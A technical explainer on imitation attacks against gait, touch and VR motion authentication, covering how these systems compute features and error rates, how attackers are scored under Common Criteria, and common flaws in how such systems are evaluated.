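# Imitation Attacks on Gait and Motion Authentication: What the Attacker Needs and How to Test Resistance

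## How a motion authenticator works and how its errors are counted

A motion authenticator decides from a person's movements whether that person is the enrolled user of a device. The movements can be a walk, a swipe across a touchscreen, a typing rhythm, or the turns of head and hands under a virtual-reality headset. Motion authentication is a branch of behavioural biometrics, the automated recognition of people by how they act. The US standards institute NIST lists gait, typing speed, screen pressure and the angle of a held phone as examples in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies. Motion authentication is convenient because the user only has to walk or type as usual. But people walk in public, and anyone who can watch a walk can try to copy it. An imitation attack, also called a mimicry attack, is an attempt to gain acceptance by reproducing the enrolled user's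 movements. The enrolled user is the victim, and the person who copies the movements in front of the sensor is the imitator.

An Android option called on-body detection keeps a phone unlocked while someone carries it, once its owner has unlocked it. Google's *Choose when your Android phone can stay unlocked* explains that the phone stores accelerometer data on the owner's walk, which helps it tell when it is being carried. Samsung's instructions, updated in July 2026, describe the same option on Galaxy phones. The stated purpose is only to tell whether the phone is on a body, so the option should not be counted as a lock that recognises gait. For logging in, NIST permits biometrics of any kind only together with a physical authenticator, something the user has. It also lets online services monitor typing cadence during a session as one possible sign of fraud.

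Research proposals go much further. *Real-world continuous smartwatch-based user authentication* (Al-Naffakh, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,000 hours of smartwatch data collected from 60 people and proposes checking the wearer's identity continuously through the day. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the finger and the hand movement behind it whenever someone enters a PIN or touches a fingerprint reader. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (Hizeh, Alshaibani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to recognise 95 worshippers from the phones in their front trouser pockets during the nightly prayers of Ramadan.

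### From the pocket to a list of numbers

Kumar, Isik and Mohan (2023), in *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, built a fairly ordinary gait authenticator and then attacked it with a collection of recorded walks. Their system is a good example of how such authenticators work. Fifty-five people walked up and down a corridor about 100 metres long, in two separate sessions, with a phone in the right trouser pocket. The phone's inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, a gyroscope, which measures how fast the phone turns, and a magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field. A fourth data stream gives the phone's orientation.

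Next, the software smooths out occasional spikes in the raw readings by replacing each reading with the average of a few neighbouring ones. Kumar and colleagues, who take 46 readings a second, average three. Averaging many more would also remove quick movements that help to tell people apart.

A phone can also lie in a pocket upside down or back to front, and the same step then appears on different axes. Authenticators usually handle this by computing the magnitude √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same however the phone lies but discards the direction of the movement. Hizeh and colleagues compared magnitudes, supplemented by the parts of the acceleration along and across gravity, with a more elaborate method that rotates every reading into a common frame of compass directions. The two methods' error rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so losing the direction made little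 difference in that setting.

The software then has to cut one long signal into pieces. It can split the signal into gait cycles, each running from one step of a foot to the next step of the same foot, or into fixed lengths of time regardless of where a step begins. The stretch of data used for one decision is called a window. Kumar and colleagues use eight-second windows that start every four seconds, so the first decision comes after eight seconds and a new one follows every four seconds.

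Most researchers now prefer fixed-length segments, though the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Al-Naffakh and colleagues report equal error rates (defined below; lower is better) of 0.65% to 28% for published systems that use fixed-length segments and 5% to 33.3% for those that use gait cycles. They suspect the difference arises because cycles are hard to find reliably. In their own table of studies, however, every cycle-based system with a reported equal error rate was tested on data from a different day than its training data, while the 0.65% comes from a same-day test, which is much easier. Kumar and colleagues cite better evidence, a comparison on the same data set in which the system using fixed-length segments was 92.7% correct and the one using cycles was 79.1% correct, but the two systems also differed in how they compared segments.

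The software summarises the signal in each window as a set of numbers called features. Kumar and colleagues compute 34 per axis, including the mean, the spread, the number of peaks, the number of times the signal crosses its mean, and measures of how much of the movement falls at each frequency. They do the same for the magnitude, which gives 136 features per sensor, and the system keeps the 30 that best separate the user from other people. An imitator therefore has to match these numbers, and a walk that looks right to a bystander may still produce the wrong ones.

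### Stored patterns and trained classifiers

The older way to reach a decision is to measure the distance to a stored pattern. Gafurov and Snekkenes (2009), in *Gait Recognition Using Wearable Motion Recording Sensors*, find the gait cycles in a walk, drop those at the beginning and the end, bring the rest to a common length and average them into one typical cycle. In its simplest form the comparison takes the Euclidean distance between the stored cycle *a* and the new cycle *b*, each consisting of 100 values:

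s = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₀ − b₁₀₀)²]

A small distance means a similar walk, and the system accepts the walk if the distance is below a limit. When 50 people each carried a sensor in a trouser pocket, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%.

If two cycles are compared point by point and the foot lands slightly later in one of them, the peaks no longer line up and the distance grows, even though the movement is nearly the same. Dynamic time warping corrects for this by stretching and squeezing the time axis, while keeping the points in order, until the two curves fit as well as possible. It then adds up the remaining differences. For example, a stored cycle of 0, 2, 0, 0 and a new one of 0, 0, 2, 0 differ by 2 at two points. Dynamic time warping matches the peak to the peak and the zeros to the zeros, which reduces the distance to zero. This requires more computation than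 a point-by-point comparison. *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition*, a 2015 review, includes a system that computed a simpler distance on the phone and left time warping to a server.

The other way is to train a classifier, a model that learns from examples to distinguish the user from everybody else. Kumar and colleagues train a separate classifier for each of their 55 users. Each is trained on an average of 22 windows from the user and 270 from other people, five from each of the other 54, plus synthetic user windows generated to even out the numbers. They test the classifier on the second session, which is not used in training. All the examples of "other people" come from participants who walked naturally, so the training data includes no deliberate imitations of the user.

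A phone maker may not have other people's data when a customer enrols. Ling and colleagues therefore use a one-class model, which learns only from the owner's touches and rejects any that differ too much from them. One system in the 2015 review combines the two approaches by feeding time-warping distances into a classifier.

The same chain serves other kinds of movement, with different raw material:

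- For touch, Ling and colleagues combine the IMU with the grid of electrical readings from the touchscreen, which reflects the shape of the finger as well as its movement. In touch systems a window is often a number of gestures instead of a number of seconds.
- Typing systems work mainly from the times at which keys go down and come up.
- A virtual-reality headset tracks the position and rotation of the head and of the hand controllers.
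- Gait recognition from video starts with a camera at a distance and commonly extracts the walker's silhouette. The person carries no sensor and may not know that a camera is running.

### Counting the errors

Whatever the method, the result is a score and a threshold. (A distance becomes a score if one reverses its sign, so that higher means more alike.) The system accepts when the score lies above the threshold. No two walks by the same person are identical, so any threshold will sometimes turn away the owner and sometimes admit a stranger. The two error rates are:

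FRR (false reject rate) = rejected attempts by the enrolled user ÷ all attempts by the enrolled user

FAR (false accept rate) = accepted attempts by other people ÷ all attempts by other people

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of FAR and FRR at a fixed threshold.

An invented example shows how changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose an owner makes ten attempts and scores 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45. Ten strangers make one attempt each and score 0.72, 0.63, 0.55, 0.49, 0.42, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.12.

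| Threshold | Owner rejected (FRR) | Strangers accepted (FAR) | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20% |
| 0.68 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 20% |
| 0.75 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 25% |

The EER is 20%, at a threshold of 0.60. The HTER is also 20% at both 0.50 and 0.68, but the system admits three times as many strangers at 0.50 as at 0.68, so HTER alone is a poor measure of security. Averaged over all classifiers and sensor combinations, the ordinary models of Kumar and colleagues have an HTER of 10% and a FAR of 6%, so they reject their own users about 14% of the time.

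A different drawback of the EER is that hardly anyone would run a system at that threshold. Designers usually accept more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances, because the owner can try again or type a PIN. NIST requires that a biometric system wrongly match at most one stranger in 10,000. Ling and colleagues report an EER of 0.27% with 38 people, Al-Naffakh and colleagues report 0.7% at best in everyday life, and Hizeh and colleagues report about 7.6% when enrolment and testing were on different nights. None of these figures measures how often the owner would fail at a threshold strict enough to meet NIST's requirement.

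Error rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance's rules for certifying biometric products, counts whole transactions, which may contain several tries and should last no more than 30 seconds. Kumar and colleagues count single windows. A stranger with a 5% chance of getting in on each independent try would have a 14% chance over three tries, so a rate per window is not equivalent to a rate per transaction. The FIDO Alliance also requires laboratories to measure FAR and FRR at the same fixed threshold. If the sensor captures nothing usable in any try of a transaction, the transaction counts as a rejection in the FRR.

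The "other people" in the FIDO Alliance's formula are zero-effort impostors, who behave normally and make no attempt to resemble the victim. The FIDO Alliance adds that the resulting FAR does not show how a system behaves under a dedicated attack, and NIST gives much the same reason for restricting the use of biometrics. Suppose, in the invented example, that an imitator studies the owner and then scores 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.69 and 0.73. The system accepts four of the five attempts at a threshold of 0.60 and two at 0.68, while the figures in the table stay the same. The share of imitation attempts that a system accepts is the attack success rate, which has to be measured in a separate test. Certification documents call it the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR).

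### Imitation, replay and injection

An imitator moves in front of the sensor, or with the sensor in a pocket, so the sensor records a real movement by the wrong person. An attacker can also bypass the sensor and feed data into the system behind it. The data in such an injection attack may be recorded, altered or wholly artificial, and if it is a recording of the victim, the attack is called a replay attack. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee, distinguishes presentation attacks, which happen at the capture device, from injection attacks, which replace the captured sample before the software extracts features from it. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) shows both on a diagram of nine points of attack, which also include the comparison, the score, the decision and the store of enrolled patterns.

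The FIDO Alliance lists replay among attacks at the sensor, while Carta lists it under injection. Both make sense for a face camera, since an attacker can hold a screen up to the lens or feed the video into the system after the camera. Replay at an accelerometer is harder, because the attacker would have to physically move the phone through the recorded motion. In motion authentication, "replay" therefore normally means feeding recorded readings into the system after the sensor.

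This difference determines which defences work. Replay and injection usually require write access, meaning the ability to change data or software inside the device, and encrypted channels between the components can block them. Kumar and colleagues point out that imitation requires no write access. Encrypting the stored patterns does not affect imitation, because the imitator never touches them. The false walk enters through the same sensor as a genuine one, and the system then encrypts, processes and compares it.

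Kumar and colleagues also argue that an attacker with write access has already taken over the device and so would have no reason to fool the authenticator. This is convincing when the phone itself decides whether to unlock, but less so when a bank or an employer receives motion data over a network, because the attacker may be sending false readings from their own phone. NIST therefore advises services to check the integrity of the sensor and the device, and names sensor emulators as one of the threats. Standards for testing this are still being developed. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that the international standard on injection attacks would probably need almost two more years, although the FIDO Alliance had already added its own requirements.

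## Describing the attacker: time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge

An attack success rate depends on both the system and the attacker. Kumar and colleagues review one gait experiment in which trained mimes failed to get in after rehearsing for ten minutes. They also review work in which a single imitator, walking on a treadmill with feedback from the sensor data, got in far more often than a stranger would. An owner can't judge a phone's safety from either result, because it depends on whether the likely attacker is a pickpocket or a flatmate with weeks to practise. If a tester publishes a success rate without describing the attacker, nobody can compare it with another system's rate or decide whether it matters.

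Overall error rates also rest on an assumption about attackers. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014), in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, combine the two ways of wrongly letting someone in:

combined FAR = ω × attack success rate + (1 − ω) × FAR against zero-effort impostors

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and can represent the share of deliberate attacks among all attempts by the wrong person. If a hypothetical system accepts 40% of imitators and 6% of strangers, its combined rate is 9.4% with ω at 0.1 and 23% with ω at 0.5. Tekampe and colleagues expect few attacks at a supervised airport gate and more on unsupervised portable devices, so a weight chosen for an airport would not suit a phone.

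### Scoring the effort

The usual scale for an attacker's effort comes from *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation handbook of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The scale expresses effort as attack potential, the sum of points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for a fortnight; 4 for a month; 7 for two months; 10 for three; 13 for four; 15 for five; 17 for six; 19 for anything longer |
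| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high.

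Elapsed time covers everything from finding the weakness to carrying out the attack. Expertise means general technical knowledge. A proficient attacker is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Knowledge of the system depends on how closely the developer guards the information. Restricted information circulates under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical information.

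The window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult beyond that. Specialised equipment is not readily available, but an attacker can get it without undue effort. Bespoke equipment is made to order, very expensive or under controlled distribution.

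Older papers use a coarser scale for time. *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, by Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess, gives 4 points for up to a month and 10 points for up to three months, with no step in between. Six weeks of work therefore scores 10 points in their table and 7 in the current one. The other factors and the bands are the same, but a reader who compares totals from different years needs to recalculate the points for time.

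To evaluate a product, the laboratory lists the possible attacks, scores each one and carries out those whose outcome is in doubt. Only successful attacks count against the product, and the one with the lowest score determines the result. Common Criteria gives the example of a product whose maker claims resistance to attackers with high potential. If a 21-point attack breaks it, the product fails, and the laboratory can confirm only that it resists attackers with moderate potential.

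Such testing has five levels, and a laboratory need not search for attacks beyond the level the maker chose. At the third level, the product has to resist attackers rated up to enhanced-basic. It can pass even if a 15-point attack defeats it, provided that no attack with a lower score does. Anyone reading a certificate therefore needs to know the level as well as the result.

The point values are a convention. According to Common Criteria, they "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. It also permits intermediate values near the boundary of a range. Biometric products have a separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), with its own binding annex on attack potential. A laboratory that certifies a biometric product under that standard should take its values from the annex.

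The ISO/IEC standard groups mimicry with surgery to embed another person's biometric characteristic, as ways of modifying one's own characteristics. It leaves both to vulnerability analysis and excludes them from objective testing of attack detection, on the ground that mimicry "requires special skills to be developed" by the test subjects. This makes some sense for fingerprints and faces, but copying the owner is the obvious attack on a walk or a swipe, and researchers have easily found volunteers to try it. A buyer should not assume that a laboratory working to this standard has tested the sensor against imitators.

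### Two attacks, rated

The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a published evaluation. In one attack, a colleague watches the owner swipe to unlock a phone a few times over lunch, then picks it up and copies the gesture when the owner leaves the table. In the other, an imitator trains for six weeks to reproduce the owner's walk, guided by sensor data.

| Factor | Brief shoulder surfing | Six weeks of sensor-guided gait training |
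|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 1 (basic) | 15 (moderate) |

With the older time scale, the gait attack would total 18 points, which is still moderate. But the rating also depends on how the evaluator classifies the equipment. The attack gets 4 points for equipment if a treadmill and a system for displaying sensor readings count as specialised. If the evaluator decides they don't, because any gym has the treadmill and any phone has the sensors, the total on the newer scale drops to 11, which is enhanced-basic.

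Access gets only one point on the assumption that the imitator already has a recording of the owner's walk and needs only a short time with the phone. Henniger and colleagues give 10 points for the window of opportunity when an attacker has to lift a usable fingerprint from something an uncooperative victim has touched. If a recording of the walk is as hard to get, the gait attack's total rises to 24 points, which is in the high band. The same attack can therefore fall in any of three bands, depending on which defensible values the tester chooses. A tester who publishes a total should also publish the five values behind it, with a line of justification for each.

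An attack with several steps can also be rated in more than one way. Henniger and colleagues rate each step separately. If the attacker needs all of the steps, the hardest one sets the rating, and if any one of several routes will do, the easiest sets it. In their estimates, lifting a fingerprint rates 14 points, making a dummy finger from the image rates 8, and getting past a check that the finger is alive rates 22. The whole attack therefore rates 22 with the check and 14 without it. Using only the hardest step is simple but ignores the effort the other steps take, so a gait attack with 14 points for getting the recording and 15 for the training would rate 15, well short of the 24 above.

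A single total also combines the effort of inventing an attack with the effort of repeating it. Tekampe and colleagues consider this an important drawback, because finding a weakness may take months of research while exploiting it takes minutes. They follow the practice for smart cards and rate the identification and exploitation phases separately. Research time counts only towards identification, while access counts towards both phases.

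For imitation, the split distinguishes methods that may have similar totals. An imitator who spends six weeks learning one person's walk has to start again with the next victim. The collection of recorded walks that Kumar and colleagues assembled takes a lot of effort to build, but only once. For each new victim, the attacker then only has to find a recorded walk close to the victim's and ask the person who produced it to walk that way again. An employer with ten thousand phones to protect should worry more about the attack that is easier to repeat, but the difference matters little to someone with one determined enemy.

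The factors can also replace one another. An expert may need a day for something that takes a layman months, and a free tool can make the expert unnecessary. Tekampe and colleagues want evaluators to rate every sensible combination and use the lowest total, since attackers will look for the easiest route.

### What the points leave out

Attack potential measures the time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge an attack requires, not how often it works, so an attack with a higher score can be less likely to succeed. The six weeks of gait training in the illustration correspond to a real experiment, in which the imitator repeatedly stopped improving and the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion. By contrast, the ordinary models that Kumar and colleagues trained accepted strangers 6% of the time on average. A stranger who puts the phone in a pocket and walks off would score about 1 point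 and still sometimes be accepted.

Common Criteria leaves reliance on unlikely chance out of the basic model, though an evaluator may cite it to justify a rating. Henniger and colleagues do bring chance into the score, for an attacker who makes no effort to imitate anyone and hopes to be a natural look-alike of some victim. They calculate how many different people such an attacker must try to impersonate for a 95% chance of at least one false acceptance:

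N = log(1 − 0.95) ÷ log(1 − FAR)

For a fingerprint system with a FAR of 0.05%, N is about 5,990. They convert this into a long elapsed time and arrive at 14 to 20 points, moderate to high, for an attack that requires no skill. At a FAR of 6%, the same formula gives 49 people. This is only a rough guide for gait, because the formula treats the attempts as independent and the 6% is an average over many models and single windows. Still, 49 is few enough that the look-alike attack takes little effort. The number of people needed also explains how a zero-effort attempt can score 1 point in one calculation and 20 in another, since the lower score is for a single try and the higher one is for enough tries to make success against somebody nearly certain.

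Counting the tries an attack needs is another way to account for its reliability. Tekampe and colleagues propose rating the window of opportunity in the exploitation phase as easy if an attack works within about one to three tries, medium if it takes five to ten, and difficult if it takes more than fifty. This suits motion authenticators because a phone that asks for the PIN after a few failures stops an imitator who succeeds once in thirty tries. The scale is less useful for a system that checks the user continuously in the background and tolerates an occasional mismatch.

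A low average success rate can hide an attack that works reliably. Tekampe and colleagues point out that a system may recognise 99% of fakes and still be insecure, because the remaining 1% may include a "golden fake" that works repeatedly. In a test with human imitators, the equivalent is one person who gets in as one particular victim nearly every time while everybody else fails. A test report should therefore include the effort score, the success rate and how much that rate varies across attacker-victim pairs.

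The scale does not measure physical talent either. Expertise in Common Criteria means knowledge of the technology, so a professional mime who knows nothing about accelerometers counts as a layman and scores 0. The mime's years of training do not count as elapsed time, since they were not spent on this attack. A natural resemblance between imitator and victim also adds no points. A tester should record talent and resemblance separately from the rating, because even a fair rating does not show how the imitators were chosen.

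### Zero, minimal and high effort

Gait researchers have their own, simpler grades. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three, according to the number of attempts and the training and help that the imitator gets:

- A zero-effort attempt is one by a zero-effort impostor, as in the ordinary FAR. Some earlier papers call this the friendly scenario.
- In a minimal-effort attempt the tester picks imitators for their acting skill, build or sex, and they deliberately copy the victim. Their preparation goes no further than walking beside the victim or watching videos or plots of the sensor readings, and they make a couple of attempts at most.
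- In a high-effort attempt the imitator trains for days or weeks with numerical feedback, or uses a machine such as a treadmill. An attack by a walking robot would also belong here.

The grades do not match the bands exactly. The following conversion, again an illustration, assumes that the attacker has public knowledge of the system, easy access to the phone, and any recordings the attack requires.

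| Grade | Assumptions | Points | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | one stranger, one try | 1 | basic |
| Minimal effort | up to a week, layman or proficient, standard equipment | 1–5 | basic |
| High effort | several days to six weeks, proficient, specialised equipment | 9–15 | basic to moderate |

On these assumptions, even six weeks of training falls below the high band, so "high effort" in a gait paper is not the same as "high attack potential". The basic band includes both the stranger who makes no effort and the imitator who has studied videos for a week. These are the most likely attackers of a motion authenticator, and the main purpose of an imitation test is to tell them apart. The gait grades are therefore more useful for designing the test, while the points are more useful for comparing its results with those for other kinds of product.

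Handwriting research raised the question of attacker skill before most of the gait work was done. In *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security* (2007), Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose argued that researchers were too optimistic in assuming naive or barely motivated forgers. They compared naive forgeries, which were samples of other people's ordinary writing, with forgeries by people who had shown a talent for it and then been trained, and with forgeries that a computer assembled from fragments of handwriting. Some people were much better forgers than others, and simple training made them better still. Some writers were also much easier to forge. The computer's forgeries were at least as effective as those of the best human forgers in the study.

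These results undermine any test that uses a single kind of attacker. If forgers differ so much in ability, the average result for randomly chosen volunteers is a poor guide to how well a serious attacker's recruit would do. And if training helps, a result from untrained volunteers shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve. Ballard and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of whether handwriting is genuine, so a tester cannot pick out the good forgeries by eye and has to use the system's scores.

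Computer-generated forgeries need more care in a motion test. They make a model easier to probe, because testers don't have to find and train talented imitators. But a synthetic walk is only a series of numbers, so an attacker has to inject it behind the sensor unless somebody can perform it with the phone in a pocket. A model that accepts synthetic walks has a weakness, but testers need a human imitator to show whether anyone can exploit it through the sensor.

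Later authors make the same demand in other fields. Tekampe and colleagues treat strangers and deliberate attackers as two classes with separate error rates, and let the tester weight them. Research on headset privacy still largely fails to meet the demand, as the next part shows.

### Knowledge of the victim and knowledge of the system

In the Common Criteria table, "knowledge" means knowledge of the product. A fingerprint attacker also needs the victim's fingerprint, and an imitator needs to know how the victim moves. No factor covers these needs directly, so evaluators have to count them under time or access. CEN's *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft, treats access to the person's biometric characteristics as a separate factor from access to the product. This works better for imitation attacks, because an attacker can know a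 great deal about the victim and nothing about the system, or the reverse.

Knowledge of the victim forms a ladder with roughly four rungs:

1. The attacker knows the victim's height, build, age and sex, and can recruit someone similar.
2. The attacker has watched the victim move, in person and in real time.
3. The attacker has video and can watch it repeatedly and in slow motion.
4. The attacker has sensor data from the victim.

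Knowing only the target's physical characteristics may help an attacker very little. Kumar and colleagues found that imitators who physically resembled their targets had no clear advantage over those who did not, although earlier gait studies had suggested that people of the same sex might pose a threat. Having sensor data as well as video probably helps most when the attacker is imitating a walk. Video shows the outline of the movement but not the forces on a phone in a trouser pocket, and Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which numerical feedback helped imitators more than visual feedback. Sensor data may add less for a large gesture in virtual reality, because an onlooker can see much of what the headset records. Tests in virtual reality have compared imitators with no knowledge, with live observation and with video.

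An attacker's knowledge of the system has three main levels. At the lowest, the attacker knows only that the device checks movements, which is already useful because someone unaware of the check has no reason to imitate anything. At the middle level, the attacker knows which sensors the system reads and which features it computes. At the highest, the attacker sees the score after each attempt. The attacker can then tell whether the last change helped, which is not possible from a bare rejection, and can practice systematically.

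The points for knowledge of the system depend on how secret the information is, not how useful it is, so they do not follow this ladder. Knowing the list of features adds 0 points if the developer has published it and 7 if only the development team has it. Secrecy therefore raises the rating without making the movement any harder to copy, and the advantage disappears once somebody leaks the list. Henniger and colleagues observe this with checks for live fingers, which often work only as long as attackers do not know the principle behind them. A careful tester gives at least one group of imitators the features and the scores, to find out how well the system resists imitation without secrecy.

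Published attacks sit at different points on the two ladders. Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who need not know the learning algorithm or its settings but has recordings of the victim's gait and can get hold of the phone. That attacker is near the bottom of the system ladder and at the top of the victim ladder. In a 2007 experiment that they review, 13 imitators started with no knowledge of how the target walked but saw sensor plots and a match score on a large screen. Describing both attackers only as "skilled" would hide from readers that the experiments tested nearly opposite things.

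In the related field of motion privacy, attackers do measurably better when they know how the system works. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 134 papers on headsets for virtual and augmented reality, distinguish oblivious adversaries from adaptive ones. An oblivious adversary does not know that software has altered the motion data to protect the user. An adaptive adversary knows how the protection works and can retrain on altered data or switch to a movement that the software does not alter. Where researchers have tested both, the adaptive adversary has consistently done better. Yet of 50 papers on defences, 26 test only oblivious adversaries, 11 test only adaptive ones and 5 report results for both. These adversaries try to identify people or infer things about them, so the numbers do not apply to imitation, but testing only against an ignorant attacker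 carries the same risk there.

### How exposed motion data are

Whether a tester should assume an attacker with sensor data depends on how easily such data can leave the victim's control. Headset data can do so very easily. Ibragimov and colleagues base their threat model on the fact that a headset must record movement to work and passes that data on in ordinary use, so nobody needs to steal a password or intercept traffic.

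The company behind the device or its operating system gets the raw data before any software can protect them, but it is easy to identify and hold to account. Applications receive motion data through programming interfaces while they run. Other users can record the victim's avatar, the figure that represents the victim in a virtual space, and estimate from the recording how the victim's joints moved. The victim may never learn who did this. Stored recordings also end up in research datasets, application logs and game leaderboards. One dataset contains recordings of as many as 105,000 users, collected from material that people had uploaded publicly.

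An attacker who films someone walking on the street gets video but not the phone's accelerometer readings. Watching a victim's avatar in a shared virtual space brings the attacker closer to the victim's data, because the avatar's movements come from the same head and hand tracking that an authenticator could use. The attacker's copy is still imperfect. Ibragimov and colleagues note that recordings of avatars may be short, partly hidden or taken from a bad angle, that applications may receive only some of the channels, and that stored data may have a lower sampling rate.

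The recordings of 105,000 users are also less useful to an imitator than their number suggests. An attacker who wants to get into one person's account has to find that person's recording among pseudonyms. Of the 62 attack papers in the review, 49 deal with recognising people or linking their accounts by how they move, and this research could help with the search. But a recording good enough to recognise someone may still be of little use for teaching another person to move the same way, and the review does not cover imitation.

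Phones differ from headsets because they do not show other people the accelerations recorded in the owner's pocket. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker breaches a database of gait recordings or lures the victim into installing an app, for instance by promising a discount. Both are plausible, but each adds a step that an attacker targeting a headset can often skip. A headset test that gives imitators nothing beyond video is therefore hard to justify. For gait authentication on a phone, observation and video are reasonable test conditions for an everyday attacker, while imitators with sensor data represent someone who has already got an app onto the victim's phone or broken into a database.

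## Measuring the baseline against strangers who make no effort

A tester first measures the FAR against zero-effort impostors, then compares every later result with it. An attack success rate of 20% is alarming if the system accepts 1% of strangers, but it is little evidence that imitation helps if the system already accepts 18%.

The strangers' and imitator's acceptance rates are comparable only at the same threshold. In the earlier invented example, imitation quadruples the risk at both 0.60 (from 20% to 80%) and 0.68 (from 10% to 40%). A tester who took the strangers' rate at 0.60 and the imitator's at 0.68 would conclude that imitation only doubles the risk (from 20% to 40%). The FIDO Alliance prevents this error by requiring the baseline and attack tests to use the same threshold, which the vendor sets to match its claimed FAR.

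### Comparing everyone with everyone

In FIDO certification, each test subject enrols and then makes ten attempts to be recognised as themselves. The software stores all the data, and the laboratory later compares each person's attempts offline with everyone else's enrolled pattern. The 25 people required at the lower levels can supply 25 × 24 × 10 = 6,000 stranger comparisons from 250 attempts, though these are far from independent because each person appears in hundreds of them. The laboratory must also check that the offline software reaches the same decisions as the live system, and it may not discard inconvenient data after seeing the scores.

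Testers can reuse a zero-effort impostor's recordings against every victim because the impostor moves the same way whoever the victim is. An imitator targets one victim, so each attacker-victim pair needs new attempts, which makes imitation tests much smaller than baseline tests.

The FIDO Alliance cautions that the resulting FAR does not provide "any information" on how the product would behave under a dedicated attack. *Mobile biometrics*, a paper on evaluating phone authentication, argues that most published schemes come with little more than accuracy figures against zero-effort impostors, which gives a false sense of progress.

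In an offline comparison of phone data, the strangers' stored attempts may come from their own phones, whereas a thief would use the victim's. Because screens and sensors differ between phones, the classifier can then tell phones apart instead of people. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) measured this and similar effects on almost 1.2 million swipes that 515 people made over 31 days. Mixing phone models changed the mean EER by 3.2 to 5.8 percentage points. Mixing is realistic only where the attacker can send data from any device, as with a service that checks users over a network.

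### Testing on a different day

A real system is trained on its owner's earlier movements and then used to classify later ones. A researcher with a finished set of recordings can instead pick training data at random from the whole period, so the model is trained on some movements that came after the ones it is tested on. Eberz (2018), in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, found that 10 of 25 published systems were evaluated this way and that the evaluations of another five did not explain how training data was chosen. On Eberz's own data, random selection lowered the EER by as much as 80%, which would make a true 10% look like 2%. The effect was strongest in data collected over longer periods.

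Later work on other kinds of movement has found similar results. For swipes, Georgiev and colleagues found an effect of 3.8 percentage points of EER. A typing system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) was 95.0% accurate when its training data included part of the second session, and 86.4% accurate when it was trained on the first session alone.

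Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, followed 183 headset users through weekly classes. From about five minutes of movement, their model identified the right person 72% of the time when trained on other parts of the same session, and 49% of the time when trained only on earlier weeks. These figures do not convert into a FAR or FRR, because picking one person out of 183 is harder than checking a claimed identity. In a separate analysis, they trained on one week and tested on another. The chance that the model ranked the true person above a randomly chosen other person fell from an estimated 86% after one week to 74% after seven, compared with 50% for guessing.

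Same-day testing misses any drop in the owner's scores on later days. If the scores do drop, the maker has to lower the threshold to keep rejections tolerable, which lets in more strangers and imitators. An imitation test at a threshold suited to same-day data will then understate the risk in use. The FIDO Alliance allows laboratories to collect all their data in one visit, reasoning that the test focuses on the FAR. That is reasonable for fingerprints but a poor model for gait tests.

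### Strangers the model has not seen

If the strangers in the test also supplied data to train the classifier, the model has already learned to reject them in particular. A phone thief will not have supplied training data, but a company that wants to catch employees using each other's computers could have data on every likely attacker, so this overlap is realistic there. Georgiev and colleagues found the overlap in 80% of the 30 touch studies they reviewed, and it made a difference of 2.55 percentage points in their own data. Eberz found that it lowered the EER by 22% for mouse movements and by up to 63% for eye movements.

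*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, the 2017 paper behind this part of the thesis, found that 13 of the 25 systems used random training data, known attackers or both. There is no information on this for another six. In a common touch set-up, the evaluation choices that Georgiev and colleagues examined changed the result by a combined 8.9 percentage points.

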